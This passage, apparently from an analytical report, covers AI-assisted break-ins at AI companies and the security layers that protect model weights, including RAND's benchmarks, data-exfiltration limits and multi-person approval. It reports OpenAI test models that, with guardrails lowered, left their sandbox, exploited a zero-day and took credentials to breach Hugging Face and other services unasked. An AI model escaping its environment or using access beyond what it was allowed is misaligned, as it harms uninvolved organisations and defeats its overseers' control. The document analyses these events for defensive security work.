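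The stolen information could also help an attacker carry out further attacks. Slack messages and meeting notes show who works on what and how colleagues talk, which would make an impersonation more convincing. Pay records could help someone choose whom to bribe. As in the Binance theft, the attacker would still have this information after their access was cut off.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

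AI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that developers share, though nobody had asked them to attack the company. OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails to test how good they were at hacking, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The models left their test environment and reached the internet, in part by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability, Fortune (2026) reports.

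OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026 and reached a production database that held the answers to the test. Hugging Face shut them out two days later and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models had done it.

The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions spread over two and a half days, an average of almost five a minute. According to Hugging Face's announcement, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the models took credentials and used them to enter several internal clusters (groups of connected computers).

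OpenAI later found that the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs was among those affected. Using exposed credentials takes little skill, so the models' main advantage was probably that they could search a great many places.

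OpenAI could perhaps have prevented the break-in by stopping the test two weeks earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted its staff to suspicious activity, and they traced it to test agents that were moving through the network in a way nobody had planned. Axios reports that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a freely downloadable model from 2025 could do the same in most networks if somebody built the right software around it. Ptacek thinks the break-in surprises people only because "you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes" (closed environments for running untrusted software). Nobody appears to have tested the claim about 2025 models on the same systems, and the zero-day makes me doubt that one would have managed every step. If Ptacek is right, the danger is greater, because an attacker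 can run a downloaded model where no AI company can watch or block it.

The case is direct evidence that AI can gain access without a person guiding the break-in. The models started with no access to Hugging Face's systems and ended up with its credentials and data. But they had advantages that an ordinary attacker would not have had. OpenAI provided the models, lowered their guardrails and presumably gave them plenty of computing power. Hugging Face also differs from OpenAI and Anthropic as a target, since anyone may download many of the models it hosts.

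### Unauthorised use of Mythos

In April 2026, while Anthropic was still restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, news outlets reported that people without permission had used the model through third parties.

Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, because Anthropic could in principle still watch these users and cut them off. But here access led to technical skill, rather than the reverse, because anyone who got past the restriction could find and exploit flaws with a tool that most other attackers did not yet have.

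The reports also show a problem with sharing a dangerous model only with trusted partners. Each partner has its own staff, contractors and accounts, which the developer controls far less than its own.

### The cases compared

| Case | People | Known cost | Access at the start | AI's part | Furthest point reached | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | One person, in OpenAI's view | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Internal staff forum | Not reached |
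| Hacktron and OpenAI, July 2026 | Three security experts | Under $3,000 for the model, plus their time | What any member of the public has | Found the forum flaw and helped to exploit it | Internal code repository | Not reached |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | A security startup | Unknown | None known | Found the way in, according to Cathedral | Sales, staff and IT data | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
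| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody directing the break-in | Unknown | None inside Hugging Face | Carried out the break-in | Production database | No known theft |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Through third parties | None known | Use of the model | No known theft |

All four of the 2026 cases involved other companies' products or accounts. Hacktron began with forum software, and Cathedral's agents began with business software. OpenAI's models used a zero-day in another company's product, and the unauthorised users of Mythos gained access through third parties. Even an AI developer that checks its own code very carefully can depend on dozens of suppliers that don't check theirs as carefully.

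This dependence becomes more dangerous as finding bugs takes less work. As an invented example, suppose a developer uses 100 outside products, each with a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that would let an outsider in. An attacker who can examine only five of them has about a 5 percent chance of finding a way in, while one who can examine all 100 has about a 63 percent chance. The second attacker's chance is higher only because they can examine more products, not because the products are worse or the attacker is better at examining each one.

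Many of these flaws would give an attacker access only to something worthless, such as a forum that holds only public questions. Hacktron's researchers got further because OpenAI's single sign-on connected its forum to its employees' accounts. The damage an attacker can do through a supplier therefore depends heavily on what the developer has connected to it.

### Were the Hacktron researchers too expert to count?

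The three researchers in the Hacktron case were already skilled at breaking into systems, which may limit what can be concluded from it. They chose to start with the forum, suspected that it would lead to employees' accounts, and knew from earlier work which part of the software to examine. A novice who asked Claude to break into OpenAI might never have thought of the forum. The case may therefore show that AI reduces the work experts have to do, while providing little evidence about whether it lets novices break in.

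Pedhapati's earlier Chrome exploit supports the objection, since VPNCentral called that process expensive and slow even with an expert guiding the model.

I think the objection is right about who broke into OpenAI, but AI could still make access more common, even if no novice ever gets any. If AI lets a team of experts do in three days what used to take them a month, the team can attack ten times as many companies, and a group that could never afford a month of experts' time may be able to afford three days.

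Novices may also need less guidance as models improve. The exploit for OpenAI's forum took one night with Opus 5, although the comparison with Chrome is imperfect because the targets were so different. At Hugging Face, the models worked without human guidance. The low-skilled attacker who used Claude and Codex broke into at least 14 companies, though apparently through known flaws.

None of these cases shows a novice breaking into a leading AI developer. Hacktron and Cathedral are both security companies, and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test run by OpenAI. There is good evidence that novices can break in somewhere, and that experts can break into a leading AI developer quickly and cheaply. From this we can infer that a novice could now break into a leading AI developer too. That inference is fairly plausible for footholds like Cathedral's, but much less plausible for what Hacktron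 did, because its researchers had to see that two unrelated weaknesses could work together.

A fair test would give people with no security training the model Hacktron used and a copy of the same forum and login system, and count how many reached an employee's account. The UK trial of novices on hacking challenges had a similar design, but its targets were practice systems.

Failed attempts are again missing from the record. Hacktron spent months studying several leading AI companies and published a success against one. Cathedral had strong reason to announce an attempt only if it succeeded.

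### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading developer's secret weights has been publicly confirmed. The best-known leak involved Meta's LLaMA model. In early 2023 Meta gave the model's weights to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Nobody had to break into Meta, because it had already given the weights to many people.

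The lack of known thefts is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a model to publish or openly sell it, since other people would soon recognise it, but poor evidence that no government has stolen one. A developer may never notice that its files were copied, and an intelligence service would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. The developer might also keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023 about a much smaller loss.

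## What separates a foothold from the model weights

Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's internal code, and Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's sales and staff data, but neither reached model weights. AI developers keep secret most of the controls between those points and the weights. RAND's benchmarks are the most detailed public account of what those controls should be, and Anthropic has published part of its own plans.

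### Which footholds count

RAND's experts counted an attack as a success only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so running code on a device with no useful permissions did not count. Without this rule, a company with a hundred infected laptops would seem much closer to losing its weights than a company with one, even if none of the laptops could reach them.

Under the rule, taking control of OpenAI's help forum would have counted as a failure if it had not led to employees' accounts and internal code. RAND treats code as sensitive if it can access the weights or affects their security. The break-in would probably count as a success if the repository held such code, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

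The rule is harder to apply to information, such as what the Binance thieves learned about the wallet team from the first computer they infected.

### RAND's benchmarks from SL2 to SL5

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND presents the benchmarks as estimated minimums, not a complete standard, and many of the figures are only examples.

| Defence | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
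|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | On servers, never on laptops | In a few centrally managed places | In physically separate setups | On a fully isolated network or in sealed devices |
| How staff use them | Relevant staff have access | Through interfaces that make copying hard | Through specialised hardware | Mostly on site |
| Login for sensitive work | Hardware key | No permanent access | Stronger random passwords and keys | No way to recover a lost key |
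| Approval | No second person required | Two people for changes to sensitive code | A wait of at least 24 hours as well | Nobody works with the system alone |
| Outgoing data | No limit | Under 1% of the weights' size per year, for one type of interface | About 5% per year over all connections, enforced by hardware | 50 GB a month from the isolated network |
| Staff | Training and phishing drills | Background checks, and screening every six months for those with access | Closer monitoring and integrity tests | Physical protection and counterintelligence support |
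| Independent layers of defence | None specified | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The same gap helps an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. Most of the barriers between an ordinary account and the weights first appear at SL3.

### Logins, copies and interfaces

At SL1, staff can confirm a login with a code from a text message or an app, which an attacker can collect with a convincing fake page. SL2 introduces a phishing-resistant login for anyone who works with the weights or the software that protects them, so these staff have no login code to give away. RAND wants a new check for every action, or at least for any action more than about a minute after the last check. This limits what an intruder can do with a session the employee has left open.

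More persuasive phishing messages do very little to help an attacker get past such a key. Better bug finding is a greater threat, because an attacker who controls the employee's computer doesn't need to steal a password. RAND requires the key only for sensitive work, so the same employee's email may be easier to get into.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights helps against both deception and bug finding. If no laptop holds the weights, an attacker who takes over a laptop still needs an account that can reach the servers that store them, and few employees have one.

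From SL3, even authorised researchers cannot read the model weights directly. They might send text or training data through an interface that the security team has reviewed, and get back only the results. An attacker who deceived one of these researchers could use the model but not copy it. The interface is also software, so better bug finding could make it less secure. RAND therefore recommends keeping its code simple and quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". A company can also check a small interface thoroughly with the same AI models that an attacker would use. However, many existing research tools need full access to the weights, so a strict interface would slow some work down.

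RAND's deadlines for installing updates are out of date. SL3 allows two days for critical updates on personal devices and seven days on production systems. If an attacker can turn a published patch into an exploit in one day, a production system that meets the deadline could still be exposed for six days. SL3 also assumes that some attackers have zero-days and calls for two independent layers of defence, so it does not rely on updates alone.

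### Approval by more than one person

SL3 allows at most 20 people to copy the weights, and any full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Nevo's arithmetic shows how much these rules could help. If each of 20 people has a 98 percent chance of staying honest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 33 percent, compared with 64 percent for 50 people. If a theft needs two dishonest people, the chance that the 20 include at least two is about 6 percent, and they would still have to find each other.

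To get a second approval, an outsider would have to deceive a second person or take over a second computer. AI makes both easier, and the Binance thieves controlled three engineers' computers, so requiring two approvals is not a very high barrier alone. At SL4, RAND adds the 24-hour wait so that an attacker who controls several employees' devices cannot propose and approve a change overnight. The wait matters more now that AI agents can carry out an attack in ten hours that might take a human team two weeks.

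RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is very small, perhaps in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or infeasible.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are so large that a company can protect them by limiting how much data leaves the systems that store them. One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 is to let approved researchers run any code on the weights but limit each researcher to 1 GB of output a month. RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief would need at most a tenth of the data, since a compressed or partial copy might be good enough. Stealing a tenth of a 1,000 GB model through one account would take 100 months, or more than eight years.

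But the same example allows up to 50 accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them would need only two months. Their quotas add up to 600 GB a year, while RAND suggests a ceiling of 1 percent a year (10 GB for this model) for the whole interface. A company that followed the example without enforcing the ceiling would be much less safe than the figure for one account implies.

Deception and bug finding can weaken the SL3 limit by giving an attacker more accounts, and a software flaw might remove it. At SL4 the company enforces the limit with hardware, such as cables that can carry data only so fast. Neither a persuasive message nor a software exploit can make such a cable faster, so an attacker in a hurry would still need another kind of access, such as through someone in the data centre.

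RAND reports heated debate about such limits, which some experts thought incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The worry about legitimate use makes sense for a model with many customers. A server that wrote 1,000 tokens a second all year would send out roughly 140 GB of uncompressed text, but 5 percent of a 1,000 GB model is only 50 GB.

### Vetting and planted employees

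AI makes background checks less reliable because applicants can use it to support a false identity. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. In the same warning, Anthropic said that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

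The warning is consistent with the low scores that RAND's experts gave small attackers for placing a candidate, because it concerns attempts, some of which may come from states. A planted employee would also begin with an ordinary account. To reach the weights, they would have to get a suitable job, pass further screening and get past the interfaces and approvals. Colleagues might notice something first. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of convicted employees who had taken data. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

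Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider planted employees difficult to detect even at the higher levels. The main defence they propose is to divide sensitive work into compartments, so that one spy can learn about only one area.

Vetting can be much weaker for people outside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms could use models without the usual bioweapons filters. Outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. These people could not copy the weights, but they had access that Anthropic denies to ordinary customers.

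### What developers say they can withstand

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it plans for more dangerous models, and the company keeps a public record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2023). In October 2024 it described controls on the weights that closely resemble RAND's SL3. Employees would get only temporary access, and they would need a hardware key, a stated reason and another employee's approval. Fake weights would act as traps for intruders. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) announced that the company had put its stricter security standard into effect, with limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and control over which software runs on staff computers.

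The standard was meant to withstand criminal gangs, corporate spies and most employees, but not everyone in RAND's OC3 category. Shortly before the announcement, Anthropic had widened an exclusion to cover all "sophisticated" insiders, even those with no link to a state. The policy defined these insiders as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The senior researcher in RAND's insider example could easily fit that definition.

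Anthropic's current safety roadmap says the company hopes and expects that its measures will still meet its goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The roadmap doesn't specify which attackers fall outside "most", and it adds that Anthropic cannot promise a particular level of protection against future attackers. The admission is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with no specific claim to check. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says advances in AI hacking drove many changes in the company's latest risk report, including changes to its appendix on weight security.

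*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by an outside critic on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic has promised too much because weights can be no safer than the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post reads this as including teams at Anthropic's own cloud providers, who already have access to the machines. The policy excluded about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, and the post considers whether this exception covers the cloud companies. The dispute is therefore partly about wording, and the post does not show that anyone at a provider has tried to steal weights.

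The post's broader point is sound and matches RAND's view that standard cloud services probably cannot meet SL4. A cloud provider's employee might already have physical access that an outside hacker lacks. Anthropic is building its own data centres and added goals for their physical security in October 2026.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been less specific. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance", according to Constantin, but it did not name any attackers in that statement. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind judged that some groups were unlikely to attempt theft at the OC3 level, which is different from claiming that its defences would stop them.

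Constantin, relaying the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited former US intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. This hiring fits RAND's benchmarks, which call for at least one security specialist with experience of state-level hackers to reach SL3 and at least ten to reach SL4. It shows that the companies take spies seriously, but not that they could stop them.

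### AI agents with employees' permissions

AI agents inside a company can make an ordinary account more useful to an attacker. An agent with no wider permissions than its user will save an intruder time, and one with wider permissions can also give the intruder access that the account does not have. At OpenAI and Binance, intruders got further by using an employee's AI tool.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to staff not authorised to see it. At the fourth of their five levels, they would ban assistants that run outside the company's own systems. An AI developer would give up a lot by doing so. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its strongest models heavily for coding and work by agents.

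Anthropic wants, by January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI check them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Such monitoring could catch an outsider who is using an employee's agent, but the records would also be valuable to a thief.

### Ideas leak more easily than weights

An attacker who wants research ideas may need only a modest foothold. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a company cannot keep them only on guarded servers. Participants in their study said even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

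Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect ideas. At 400 KB an hour, one of RAND's example limits, a 4 KB description of a training method would take 36 seconds to send, while the weights of a 1,000 GB model would take about 285 years. Constantin's article mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Such a device could record a valuable idea but could not copy weights.

A developer's ideas can be worth as much to some thieves as its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms triple the effective value of a given amount of computing power each year. A stolen technique could improve several generations of models, whereas stolen weights provide one model. But the thief would need computing power, data and engineers to use the technique, and others may soon discover it independently. A criminal who wants a dangerous model immediately would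 prefer the weights, while a rival developer or a state might prefer the ideas.

### Do the layers hold?

Supporters of layered security argue that AI can help an outsider get in but cannot provide everything else needed to reach the weights. Sceptics reply that each layer depends on software and people, and that AI is getting better at exploiting both.

The disagreement depends on how many layers of security there are and whether they are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through each layer, and that AI raises this to 50 percent. Two independent layers would then stop 75 percent of attempts instead of 99 percent. Four would stop about 94 percent, and eight about 99.6 percent. A company can therefore compensate for weaker layers by adding more, as long as they are independent. If several layers use the same operating system or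 cryptography, one flaw could defeat them all.

The break-ins at AI developers are poor evidence that layered defences stop attackers. Hacktron stopped voluntarily, so it didn't test OpenAI's remaining defences. Claude Mythos Preview's failure to break into Linux from another machine is better evidence because layered defences did stop it, though later models may do better.

The strongest evidence for the sceptics is that OpenAI's Astra models compromised a hardened network in every completed run. But that network had no real users, so the runs could not test approval by a second person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also reports that AI now helps real attackers throughout an intrusion, not just in writing exploits. Almost none of its cases involved the company's most capable models, so they may understate what attackers could do with those models.

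The evidence favours the sceptics on layers made of ordinary software, and the defenders on isolation and limits built into hardware. Similarly, at SL4 RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Its experts disagreed widely about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

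Developers have also found isolation the hardest layer to build. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly to test how much isolation would slow its staff down, and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security to match.

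RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a test that would help settle the disagreement. The AI developer gives an elite outside team an employee's login and pays it to try to reach the weights. If the team also had a current AI model without its safeguards, the result would show far more about how hard it is to get from a foothold to the weights than another break-in where the attackers stop at the first valuable thing they find.
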